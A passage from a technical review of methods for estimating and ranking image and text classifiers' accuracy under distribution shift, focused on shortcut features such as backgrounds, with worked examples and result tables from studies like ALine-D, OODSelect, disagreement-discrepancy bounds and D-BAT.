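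Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b,

and the method then assumes that

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

For a collection of satellite images, the agreement line had a slope a of 0.954 and an intercept b of −0.121. For a model with 60% source accuracy, this line gives an estimated target accuracy of 54.8%. The line fitted to the true accuracies had nearly the same slope and an intercept of −0.163, which gives 53.1%.

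This simple version can't improve on source accuracy for choosing a model. If the slope is positive, it ranks the models in exactly the same order. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often each particular pair agrees on the target. For models h and h′, it sets the average of their two transformed target accuracies equal to

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × (average transformed source accuracy − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)).

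With at least three models, these equations determine an estimate for each. The models can even be checkpoints from a single training run.

The table shows the average estimation error in percentage points for ALine-D, ATC and the ordinary disagreement estimate.

| Target data | ALine-D | ATC | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
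| Satellite images (fMoW) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon17) | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

Baek and colleagues consider the built-in check a major advantage over other estimators. On the first three datasets, a straight line explained at least 99% of the variance in both accuracy and agreement. On Camelyon17, it explained only 26% of the variance in accuracy and 23% in agreement, so a team could see from the unlabelled data that the method's assumption had failed. ALine-D still did better than ATC there, but Baek and colleagues do not establish why.

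The check tests only whether agreement is linear. Agreement and accuracy can still follow different lines, and they often do for models other than neural networks. Baek and colleagues tried random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other methods on the fog-corrupted images. The accuracies of these methods lay on the same line as those of the neural networks, but their agreement rates followed lines with different slopes and intercepts. For some of the methods, agreement was still strongly linear on several shifts, so a team could pass the check and get the wrong estimate.

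Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, found a similar gap in a theoretical analysis. They studied a simplified network with random, fixed weights in its first layer, trained to predict a number instead of a class. Whether disagreement followed a line depended on the network's size and on whether the two models shared training data or random weights. When it did, the line had the same slope as the line for error but could have a different intercept. Adding a common penalty on large weights made the relation only approximately linear.

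### Whether the check would notice a shared shortcut

A pool of shortcut models can pass the linearity check perfectly. Suppose that three models follow the background on 80%, 90% and 95% of images and otherwise choose the opposite label, independently of one another and of the bird. Two models that follow the background at rates s and r agree on a share sr + (1 − s)(1 − r) of images. This formula does not include the share of conflict examples, so each pair agrees as often on target data as on source data. The three pairs agree on 74%, 77% and 86% of images in both datasets, so their agreement rates lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of zero. The method therefore predicts that each model's target accuracy equals its source accuracy.

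| How often the model follows the background | Source accuracy (5% conflict) | Estimated target accuracy | True target accuracy (90% conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 77% | 26% |
| 90% | 86% | 86% | 18% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 14% |

The estimates are too high by 51 to 76.5 points, and they rank the models in reverse order. ALine-D gives the same results, because its correction is zero when agreement doesn't change. True accuracy is also exactly linear here, but its line slopes downwards. Baek and colleagues found the link between the two lines empirically, and it fails in this example even though agreement is still exactly linear.

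The example is extreme because none of the models uses the bird. Models that partly use it will tend to disagree more on conflict examples, where the two features point to different labels. Target agreement will then fall, which gives some warning, but experiments are needed to show whether it falls far enough.

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Accuracy on the Curve*. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets, three of which contained shortcuts: a collection of images of cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, a modified version of CIFAR-10, and Waterbirds. In the main experiments, a majority subpopulation typically made up 90% of the source data, while the target data was split equally between the majority and the minority.

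On the three datasets without shortcuts, agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly. On the three with shortcuts, agreement was consistently higher than accuracy, so using it to predict accuracy would give overestimates. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on similar shortcuts to varying degrees and therefore made many of the same errors.

On the shortcut datasets, majority and minority accuracy followed a curve even after the Φ⁻¹ transformation, and so did agreement. A linearity check might therefore have revealed a problem in these cases, unlike in the invented example. But the curve was most visible when Liang and colleagues plotted the two subpopulations separately, which a team can't do without knowing which subpopulation each target image belongs to. Plotting source against target performance mixes the subpopulations and makes the curve harder to see.

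Minority examples also never outnumbered majority ones in their target data. The overestimate could be larger when most target examples conflict with the shortcut, as in the original Colored MNIST target. Agreement might then look either more linear or less linear, depending on how much the models in the pool still use the core feature.

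## What benchmarks show about rankings under correlation shift

Researchers usually test a label-free proxy on a benchmark whose target labels they know. They compute the proxy for many models and check whether it ranks them by true target accuracy. The result depends heavily on the benchmark. If the target data contain few conflict examples, models that rely on the shortcut may be the most accurate, and a proxy that favours them will look reliable.

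### Where source accuracy already ranks models well

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports a strong correlation between source and target accuracy across a wide range of models. The datasets included variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. Baek and colleagues point out that source accuracy is therefore useful for choosing a model, though it doesn't show how accurate that model will be on the target.

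Such benchmarks are a weak test of a proxy, because one that ignored the target images and returned each model's source accuracy would rank the models almost perfectly. ATC can also return source accuracy for a model that relies only on the shortcut, so a high rank correlation on one of these benchmarks doesn't show that ATC would detect a shortcut.

A simple condition determines which of two models is better. Suppose a shortcut model beats a sound model by g points on ordinary examples and loses to it by l points on conflict examples. The shortcut model is more accurate overall whenever the share of conflict examples is below

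g / (g + l).

In the invented example where the evidence from the bird is noisy, g is 15.2 points and l is 52.3 points, which gives the earlier threshold of about 23%.

| Conflict examples in the benchmark | Accuracy, shortcut model | Accuracy, bird-only model | Does source accuracy pick the better model? | Does ATC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 84% | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 86% | 84% | Yes | Yes |
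| 30% | 79% | 84% | No | No |
| 50% | 66% | 84% | No | Yes |

Both methods pick the wrong model at 30%, but a researcher who used only the 20% benchmark would conclude that they work. The researcher might also think the 20% test was hard, since conflict examples are four times as common in it as in the source data.

### Reversals on real datasets

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where better source accuracy goes with worse target accuracy. Their main experiment used the tumour slides of Camelyon17. They started with ten networks that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. They froze all but the last layer of each network, then retrained that layer with each of ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 standard models.

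They also retrained the last layer with a method that makes models differ from one another. It trains 24 classifiers at once and minimises

classification loss + λ × similarity,

where the similarity term compares the classifiers' gradients. A gradient describes which features would most change a classifier's output, so two classifiers with similar gradients depend on similar features. Penalising this similarity pushes them towards different features. Repeating the procedure produced 24,000 more models.

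Among standard models that shared a pretraining seed, longer training tended to raise source accuracy slightly and lower target accuracy. The range of source accuracy was narrow, and some patterns were visible only in enlarged plots. The diversified models covered a much wider range, which made the decline obvious. Target accuracy first rose with source accuracy and then fell.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues kept only the standard models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten pretraining seeds together, the decline disappeared. The models had similar source accuracy but very different target accuracy, so the points formed a vertical line, as in a large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues that found no reversals. The 100 BERT runs discussed earlier follow the same pattern. Source accuracy is nearly useless for choosing among such models, even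 though it isn't negatively correlated with target accuracy.

Teney and colleagues also found reversals without deliberately training models to be different. They tested standard architectures and common training methods on five other datasets, and found reversals of varying strength on four of them. On Waterbirds, source accuracy and target accuracy peaked at different stages of training, and the same trade-off appeared between training methods. A team that used source accuracy to decide when to stop training would have kept a model with lower target accuracy.

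### Label noise combined with a shortcut

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relation between source and target accuracy. They trained networks of different widths on Colored MNIST until each fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. When few labels were wrong, networks with better source accuracy also had better target accuracy, but when more were wrong, networks with better source accuracy had worse target accuracy.

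The second experiment used satellite images from five classes. Sanyal and colleagues paired each class with certain regions of the world, so that 90% of the training images followed the pairing and the region became a shortcut. They trained about 400 models and tested them on the dataset's ordinary test images, which don't follow the artificial pairing.

| Training data and models | Relation between source and target accuracy |
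|---|---|
| Shortcut, no label noise, every label fitted | Positive |
| Shortcut, label noise, every label fitted | Negative |
| Shortcut, label noise, not every label fitted | Positive, but weaker |
| Label noise, no shortcut | Almost none |

In these experiments, the reversal required a shortcut, noisy labels and a model that had memorised the noise. The core feature can't explain a wrong label, so a network must use other features to memorise it. A larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise but also helps the network learn the core feature, so source accuracy can improve while the network becomes more sensitive to irrelevant features.

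Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses k irrelevant features, each with a weight between τ and M in size. In the target data, these features move by random amounts with spread σ, and on average they move against the classifier's weights by at least γ per unit of weight. If no example labelled positive by the classifier has a score above C, and C is at most kτγ, the shift changes the label of each such example with probability at least

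1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

For example, if every irrelevant weight is 0.1, γ = 0.25, σ = 1 and C = 1, the guaranteed probability is 6% with 50 irrelevant features, 68% with 100 and 98% with 200.

The theorem assumes that the shift works against the classifier. Sanyal and colleagues ensured this in their simulation by choosing a separate shift for each trained model, in the direction that would hurt it. The simulation shows that a reversal is possible, but gives little evidence of how often one will occur. The image experiments are better evidence because their target data didn't depend on the model.

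Teney and colleagues found reversals without adding label noise, so added noise isn't always necessary. The two results are compatible because the satellite test images only removed the artificial pairing, whereas a target that reverses a shortcut, or contains many examples that conflict with it, penalises reliance on it more heavily.

### Benchmarks that lack a harmful shortcut shift

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets for testing whether models work in new environments. They found that standard training, carefully implemented, performed as well as methods designed for new environments. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute this result to the benchmarks. They argue that many popular target sets don't contain a shift that makes the shortcut harmful, so a model can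 use the shortcut and still do well.

They call such a benchmark misspecified, meaning that it doesn't test what researchers use it to test. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), gives the main idea, which is that the correlation between shortcut and label must either reverse in the target or weaken enough relative to the noise.

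A benchmark penalises shortcut use only if it weakens the correlation enough. In the bird example, moving from 5% to 20% conflict examples weakens the correlation considerably, but the shortcut model still scores higher, so the benchmark would reward shortcut use.

According to Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. They therefore treat a strong line as a sign that a benchmark is misspecified. Most of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural changes such as new hospitals, still showed the line. To build better benchmarks, they suggest looking for real-world events that changed a correlation, such as a pandemic.

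Whether models' source and target accuracies fall on a line is an imperfect test of a benchmark, because it also depends on which models the researcher includes. Suppose three shortcut models are right on 90%, 92% and 95% of ordinary photographs and on 40%, 45% and 50% of conflict examples. In a target with 90% conflict examples, their accuracies are about 45%, 50% and 55%. The three models lie close to a rising line even though the shift is severe and all of them do badly. The pattern disappears only when the researcher adds a model that doesn't rely on the shortcut, such as the bird-only one. The absence of a line is also weak evidence that a benchmark tests for shortcuts, since a target on which every model fails has no line either.

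What a benchmark measures also depends on its training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a fourth environment to the usual three in Colored MNIST. When colour mostly matched the label in the added environment, models still did far worse in the reversed environment than in the others. When colour was reversed in the added environment, models could see during training that colour was unreliable, and their accuracy varied across environments by only single-digit amounts.

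Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) summarises this research's recommendations that researchers prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, avoid relying on averages across datasets, and choose models by criteria that reflect the intended use. Averages are a particular problem in DomainBed, where Colored MNIST is one of seven datasets and so has little effect on a method's overall score.

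There is a reasonable argument for keeping the popular benchmarks. If real hospitals usually differ in ways that preserve the line, a benchmark with the same property may predict performance at the next hospital well. It would still be a poor guide for a team worried about hospitals that don't fit this pattern, or about patients whose poor results are hidden by the average.

### Searching for hidden reversals

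A target set can show accuracy on the line as a whole and still contain many examples on which the relation reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a search method called OODSelect to find such subsets:

1. Train many models on the same source data and measure each one's source accuracy.
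2. Record which target examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Fix the number S of target examples to select.
4. Look for the S examples on which source accuracy and target accuracy have the lowest correlation across the models.

Trying every possible subset would take too long. The method instead gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

correlation(source accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

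The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The correlation is calculated after applying Φ⁻¹ to both accuracies, as in earlier work on accuracy on the line.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, using more than 35 architectures. They counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table gives the largest subset that met this standard in each target set. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the transformed accuracies follow a straight line, while the Spearman correlation compares only the rankings.

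| Target set | Models | Pearson, whole set | Largest reversed subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 4,200 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
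| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 2,804 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The Spearman correlation matters more for choosing a model, but its results are less uniform. It is positive for the PACS subset and the hospital 5 subset, so models with better source accuracy still tended to rank higher there. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say their conclusions are the same under both measures. This is true for the chest X-rays and most of the other target sets, but not for these two subsets.

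The chest X-rays are the strongest case. The models were trained on four public collections to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested on a fifth, from a single institution. Across all 71,433 target images, models with better source accuracy did better. On a subset of 40,000 of those images, source and target accuracy had a Pearson correlation of −0.97 and a Spearman correlation of −0.98, so ranking the models by source accuracy almost exactly reversed their order on the subset. For the subset of 55,000, the paper reports −0.46 in one place and −0.60 in another.

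Abnormal X-rays were about as common in the 55,000-image subset as in the full set, so class frequencies don't explain the reversal. One category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, was more common in the subset, at 68% compared with 61%. The selected patients also differed in sex, race and how often they had support devices such as chest drains. These differences were statistically significant, but the seven-point difference in pleural conditions is too small to explain the whole reversal, and these differences don't show which features the models used.

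The size of a reversed subset can exaggerate how many images a better model does worse on. Suppose a series of models with rising source accuracy is tested on 100 target images. From the weakest model to the strongest, 23 images change from wrong to right, 5 change from right to wrong and 72 stay the same, so accuracy rises by 18 points. If the search removes the 23 images that improved, accuracy on the other 77 falls by 5/77, or 6.5 points. The reversed subset then contains 77% of the images, even though the strongest model does worse than the weakest on only 5 of the 100. The correlation on that subset could be −1, because correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls and ignores how far.

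### Whether the search creates the reversal

A search for the most negative correlation will tend to find a negative one, even in data without a meaningful shortcut. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used several controls to address this problem.

They divided the models at random, using 60% to select the examples, 20% to tune the search and 20% to measure the final correlation. The reversals in the table therefore hold for models that were not used to choose the examples. In a stricter version, the two groups of models came from different architecture families, and the reversal on the chest X-rays became weaker but remained.

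Random subsets of the same size kept a strong positive correlation, except for some very small ones. The correlation was 0.84 for 40,000 random chest X-rays. Using fewer images alone therefore doesn't produce a reversal. Subsets of different sizes, found in separate searches, also overlapped more than chance would predict.

Another control selected the examples that the most models got wrong. This matters because mislabelled images can produce a reversal without any shortcut. In a task with two classes, a model that identifies the true class 90% of the time will appear to be right on 10% of mislabelled images, while a better model that does so 95% of the time will appear to be right on only 5%. On the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.44, compared with −0.98 for a searched subset of that size. On the 40,000 hardest, it was 0.64, compared with −0.97. Difficulty and wrong labels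 may contribute to the reversals, but they probably don't account for most of the effect.

This control is uninformative for many of the smaller subsets. The correlation on the hardest images was often exactly zero, probably because nearly every model got all of them wrong and there were no differences to correlate.

Tests of vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, provide some further evidence against the mislabelling explanation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested these models without training them on the source data. Models that did better on the source images also did better on the selected images, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. If the selected images were mostly mislabelled, the better vision-language models should have appeared worse on them too. The researchers warn that this does not show the models are free of shortcuts, because both sets of images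 were either new to the models or possibly in their training data.

None of these controls tests the reversal on new images. The same target examples were used to find each subset and to measure its correlation. A stronger test would search half of the target set, describe what the selected images have in common, and check whether images in the other half that match the description also show a reversal. The search produces only a list of images, with no description of what they share. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues asked AI models to write descriptions, which included "frost" and "motion blur" for the wildlife photographs, but the descriptions were not consistent enough to rely on.

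The search also needs target labels, so a team choosing a model without them can't run it. It is useful here mainly because it shows that even when source and target accuracy correlate strongly overall, selecting a model by source accuracy can give poor results for many of the people or images in the target.

### Choosing a model by ordinary validation accuracy

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, examined a setting where data are scarce and the shortcut is very strong. For most of their datasets, they used 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version of each, the shortcut matched the label 98% of the time, so each conflict group had eight training images and two validation images. They trained one network per dataset and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy.

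The table gives results for these symmetric versions and for a real medical dataset of ovarian follicles, which was already skewed. Average group accuracy counts all four groups equally, so a model that uses only the shortcut scores about 50%.

| Task | Shortcut | Validation accuracy | Average group accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
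| Smiling or not (CelebA) | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Blond hair or not (CelebA) | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Tumour or normal tissue (Camelyon17) | Colour tint from the hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Stage of a follicle | Follicle size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

The tumour detector had the highest validation accuracy, but it was right on fewer than one in ten images in its worst group. Its validation accuracy was high because the validation images contained the same shortcut as the training images.

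Delzer and Bender also made asymmetric versions of the first four datasets, in which the shortcut was less strongly tied to the label. In all four, the network trained on the symmetric version had higher validation accuracy and lower average group accuracy. On Camelyon17, the symmetric version gave 99.0% validation accuracy and 55.3% average group accuracy, compared with 88.5% and 75.4% for the asymmetric version. The networks had different validation sets, so this isn't a fair ranking of models on the same source data, but it does show that a very high validation score can come from a stronger shortcut in the data.

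The study doesn't report whether a sounder version of the network existed at another stage of training, so it doesn't show how much a better selection rule would have helped. The Colored MNIST results from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, described earlier, fill part of this gap. Training there produced much better models than the ones selected by source accuracy.

Knowing the groups doesn't solve the problem when the conflict groups are this small. With two validation images in a group, changing one prediction moves average group accuracy by 12.5 points. Suppose one model is right on 80% of a conflict group and another on 50%. On two images, the worse model will score higher 11% of the time and tie 33% of the time, so the better model won't be identified in 44% of cases.

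Delzer and Bender saw signs of this when they applied Group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss, to the networks they had already trained. They chose the final version by average group accuracy on the validation images. On the smiling task, average group accuracy in the test data was lower with the true group labels (56.3%) than with error-prone labels inferred from the network (59.6%). They attribute such anomalies mainly to the tiny validation groups.

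### How much of the evidence is direct

Most of these experiments tested source accuracy as a way to choose models, so they apply to confidence and agreement only by inference. That inference is strong for a model that uses only the shortcut, but weaker for models that also use the core feature, because their confidence and agreement might fall enough under a severe shift to correct the ranking.

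ODP-Bench is the most direct test covered so far. In it, the confidence-based MaNo score ranked models poorly on the worst groups of Waterbirds and CheXpert and only moderately well on CelebA. This is good evidence that confidence can be a poor way to choose among real models for these groups. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut, because a worst group contains only one label, so the class frequencies changed too.

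The evidence on agreement is less direct. Liang and colleagues found that agreement exceeded accuracy on three shortcut datasets, but this doesn't show that ranking models by agreement puts them in the wrong order.

The case against using entropy to choose test-time adaptation settings is also an inference. A team that compared models by entropy would normally prefer one adapted with Tent, even on Waterbirds, where Tent lowered the worst group's accuracy. But the Waterbirds experiment measured the effect of adaptation and didn't use entropy to choose between settings.

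A direct test would train a varied pool of models on a dataset such as Waterbirds and build several target sets with between 5% and 95% conflict examples, keeping the class frequencies fixed. For each target set, it would measure the proxy's rank correlation with true accuracy and the accuracy gap between the proxy's top-ranked model and the best model in the pool. Several target sets are important because a proxy can rank the best model first under mild and severe shifts and still fail in between, as ATC does in the bird example.

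## Tests that can separate a shortcut model from a sound one

Unlabelled target data can't determine a model's accuracy without further assumptions, and a shortcut model's outputs may show no sign of a problem. A team can learn more by altering the inputs, training models to disagree, assuming that the data changed in a particular way, or labelling some of the target data. All of these can expose a shortcut that confidence and agreement miss, but some are much better at detecting a problem than at choosing between two models.

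### Blurring the training images

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) describes a simple way to find conflict examples in the training data. A fully trained network classifies most of its training images by a common rule, such as treating water as a sign of a waterbird. The rule gives the wrong answer for a duck in a forest, so the network has to memorise details of that photograph. Kumar hypothesises that memorised predictions are more fragile than those based on the rule.

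The procedure blurs each training image once, strongly enough to remove fine detail but not coarse shapes and colours, and records whether the network's predicted label changes. It needs no group labels or score cut-off. On Waterbirds, predictions for conflict examples changed about ten times as often as those for other examples.

| Training images | Number | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
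| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

Kumar then split the images in each class by whether their predictions had changed, and retrained the network, sampling all four sets equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true groups.

Of the 462 flagged images, 169 were conflict examples, but retraining still worked because showing the network some ordinary images more often does little harm. According to the table, waterbirds on land went from 1.2% of the images shown to the network to about 13%, while landbirds on water went from 3.8% to about 9%. This may be why accuracy rose by 23.5 points for waterbirds on land but by 3.2 points for landbirds on water. The evidence comes from a single training run on one dataset, with one strength of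 blur and no comparison with other methods.

The test finds training examples to emphasise. Using it to rank models instead, by counting how many predictions on target images change, would probably work badly. A model that relies on the background has memorised nothing about a new photograph of a duck in a forest, so it will call the duck a landbird both before and after the blur. A model that relies on the bird loses some of its evidence and may change its answer, so it would look less stable than the shortcut model. The patch-shuffling score described earlier avoids this problem by treating a stable prediction as a warning sign, but it relies on shuffling to destroy the core feature.

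### Searching for the worst rival

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, put an upper limit on a model's target error by training a second model to contradict it. They define the disagreement discrepancy between a model h and a rival h′ as

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on target data − disagreement on source data.

A model's error is its rate of disagreement with the true labels, so

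target error = source error + Δ(h, true labels).

The team doesn't know the true labels of the target data, but it can search for the rival that makes Δ as large as possible. If that rival is at least as unfavourable to the model as the true labels are, then

target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, rival).

With finite samples, the bound needs an extra margin. For a guarantee that holds with 99% probability, this margin is about 4.8 percentage points with 5,000 source and 5,000 target examples.

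Ordinary training runs can agree because they learned the same shortcut. This search favours a rival that fits the source data using a different rule. Suppose a model always classifies by the background, and conflict examples make up 5% of the source data and 90% of the target data. A rival that classifies by the bird disagrees with the model on 5% of source images and 90% of target images, so the discrepancy is 85 points. Adding the model's 5% source error gives a bound of 90%, which equals its true target error. For the two runs that each followed the background 95% of the time, the discrepancy was zero.

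The team can't use the bound to tell which of the two models is right, though. If they test the bird model instead, its worst rival is the background model and the discrepancy is again 85 points, so its bound is 85% even though it makes no errors. Whenever two candidates are each other's worst rivals, their bounds differ only in source error, so choosing the model with the lower bound is the same as choosing the one with higher source accuracy.

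The bound can also be wrong. In the Colored MNIST example, shape and colour conflict on 32.5% of source images and 70% of target images. The discrepancy between a shape-only model and a colour-only model is therefore 37.5 points.

| Model | Source error | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-only | 15% | 52.5% | 90% |
| Shape-only | 25% | 62.5% | 25% |

The bound for the colour-only model is too low because a quarter of the labels are random, and no rival model that uses only shape and colour can reproduce them. The bound is still a much better warning than the confidence-based estimates, which put the model's error at 15%, but a team that chose the model with the lower bound would choose the wrong one.

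Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets. The table leaves out training methods designed to make the network represent source and target data similarly. Coverage is the share of cases where the true error was no higher than the predicted error.

| Method | Average gap from true accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% |
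| Bound, rival sees the network's class scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Bound, rival sees the network's internal features | 28.1 points | 100% |

None of the 11 datasets was built around a known shortcut, which matters for choosing between the two versions of the bound. Restricting the rival to the class scores makes the bound tighter, but if the network ignores the bird, those scores contain no information about the bird for the rival to use. The internal features are more likely to retain that information. Coverage with class scores also fell to 75% for the training methods left out of the table, because a rival can't behave differently on source and target data that look the same to it.

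The search for a rival can fail too. Gradient descent can't maximise disagreement directly, so it minimises a smooth loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* proves that with more than two classes, minimising the loss used by Rosenfeld and Garg can fail to find the worst rival, even with unlimited data. With ten classes, for example, the loss can favour agreement on images up to 1.8 times as common in the target as in the source, even though the rival should disagree on them. The resulting bound is too low, which makes it look tight.

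The paper's corrected loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rival gives to the model's predicted label. It gave the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift. The correction makes no difference on Waterbirds, which has two classes, because the old and new losses are equivalent in that case. When the bound was meant to fail only rarely, the true error exceeded it more often than intended under both losses.

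*ODD* (2025) tightens the bound by discouraging the rival from disagreeing where source and target data overlap. The source data usually contains a small share of conflict examples, so this change might also weaken the warning about a shortcut.

### Training models to disagree with one another

Two other methods use disagreement to produce a better model. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, which trains models one after another. The first is trained as usual. The second has to fit the source labels while paying a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data. For two classes, the penalty on each unlabelled example is

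−log(p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)),

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models would disagree if each drew its label at random.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, which trains one network with several output layers, or heads. Every head fits the source labels, but the training penalises mutual information between the heads' predictions on target data, so that one head's answer is of little use in predicting another's. A second penalty stops a head from giving everything the same label. The user then labels a few of the target examples on which the heads differ most, 16 by default, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

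Pagliardini and colleagues proved that their penalty works in a simple case where two features each predict every source label and the first model uses only one of them. If the unlabelled data contain all the combinations of features missing from the source data, in equal numbers, the second model will use only the other feature. For example, if the first model uses the background, the second can disagree with it about a photograph of a duck in a forest and still fit the source data by using the bird.

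Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds with no conflict examples in the training data, where it reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Two separately trained networks, followed by the same selection step, reached 36.0%, so the extra labels were of little use when the networks weren't trained to disagree. On images that pair a digit with a car or truck, a single label was enough to identify the better head.

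D-BAT produced large gains on similar datasets. In a ten-class version of Colored MNIST where colour predicted every training label, the better of its two models classified 90.2% of target images correctly, compared with 12.3% for standard training. On the Camelyon17 tumour slides, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1%.

How well the methods work depends on the proportion of unlabelled examples that are conflict examples. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that D-BAT does best when all the unlabelled examples are conflict examples, and DivDis does best when half are. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the proportion differed from a method's best one.

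The two penalties explain the difference. If half the target images are conflict examples, a bird model and a background model agree on the other half. D-BAT penalises the bird model for this agreement, but DivDis does not, because the two models' predictions are independent. If 90% are conflict examples, the bird model nearly always predicts the opposite of the background model. D-BAT rewards this, but DivDis penalises the bird model, which is the one the team wants, because the mutual information between the two models' predictions is now 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. If the target contains no conflict examples, neither method can separate the two features.

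The choice of network matters about as much. Benoit and colleagues found that moving from the best pretrained network to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and training more models didn't recover the loss. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% whether it trained two models or five.

This is less surprising given how many ways models can disagree. A flexible network can fit the source data and label n target images in any of 2ⁿ ways, most of them meaningless. Benoit and colleagues proved that 2n − 1 models can all differ from one another on at least half the images without any of them doing better than guessing. The methods therefore depend on the core feature being easier for the network to learn than all the other ways to disagree. If none of the models uses the core feature, labelling images will not help the team choose a good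 one.

Pagliardini and colleagues point out another way for the second model to disagree without learning anything useful. If a new camera gives all the target photographs of birds a blue tint, the second model can follow the background on ordinary photographs and do the opposite on tinted ones. It then fits every source label and disagrees with the first model on every target image, using only the background and the tint.

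DivDis also assumes that several different rules fit the source data well. On the standard version of CelebA, where some blond men appear in training, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. An older method that retrains on the network's early mistakes reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels, but 40.6% when tuned on average accuracy.

### Estimating the new mix of labels and shortcuts

A team that knows the shortcut may be able to estimate how common conflict examples are in the target data without target labels. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the images within each group stay the same between source and target, and only the group sizes change. For example, waterbirds on land look the same in both but may be more common in the target. This is the label shift assumption applied to groups instead of classes.

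The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on source data to predict the group, meaning both the bird and the background, and calibrate its probabilities.
2. Count how common each group is in the source data, and use these shares as a first guess for the target.
3. For each target image, multiply the classifier's probability for each group by the guessed target share divided by the source share, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
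4. Average these probabilities over all the target images to get a new guess, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose that landbirds on land make up 47.5% of the source data and waterbirds on land 2.5%. For a photograph of a duck in a forest, the classifier gives an 80% probability to landbird on land and 20% to waterbird on land. After the first round, the guessed target shares are 38% and 12%. The adjusted values are

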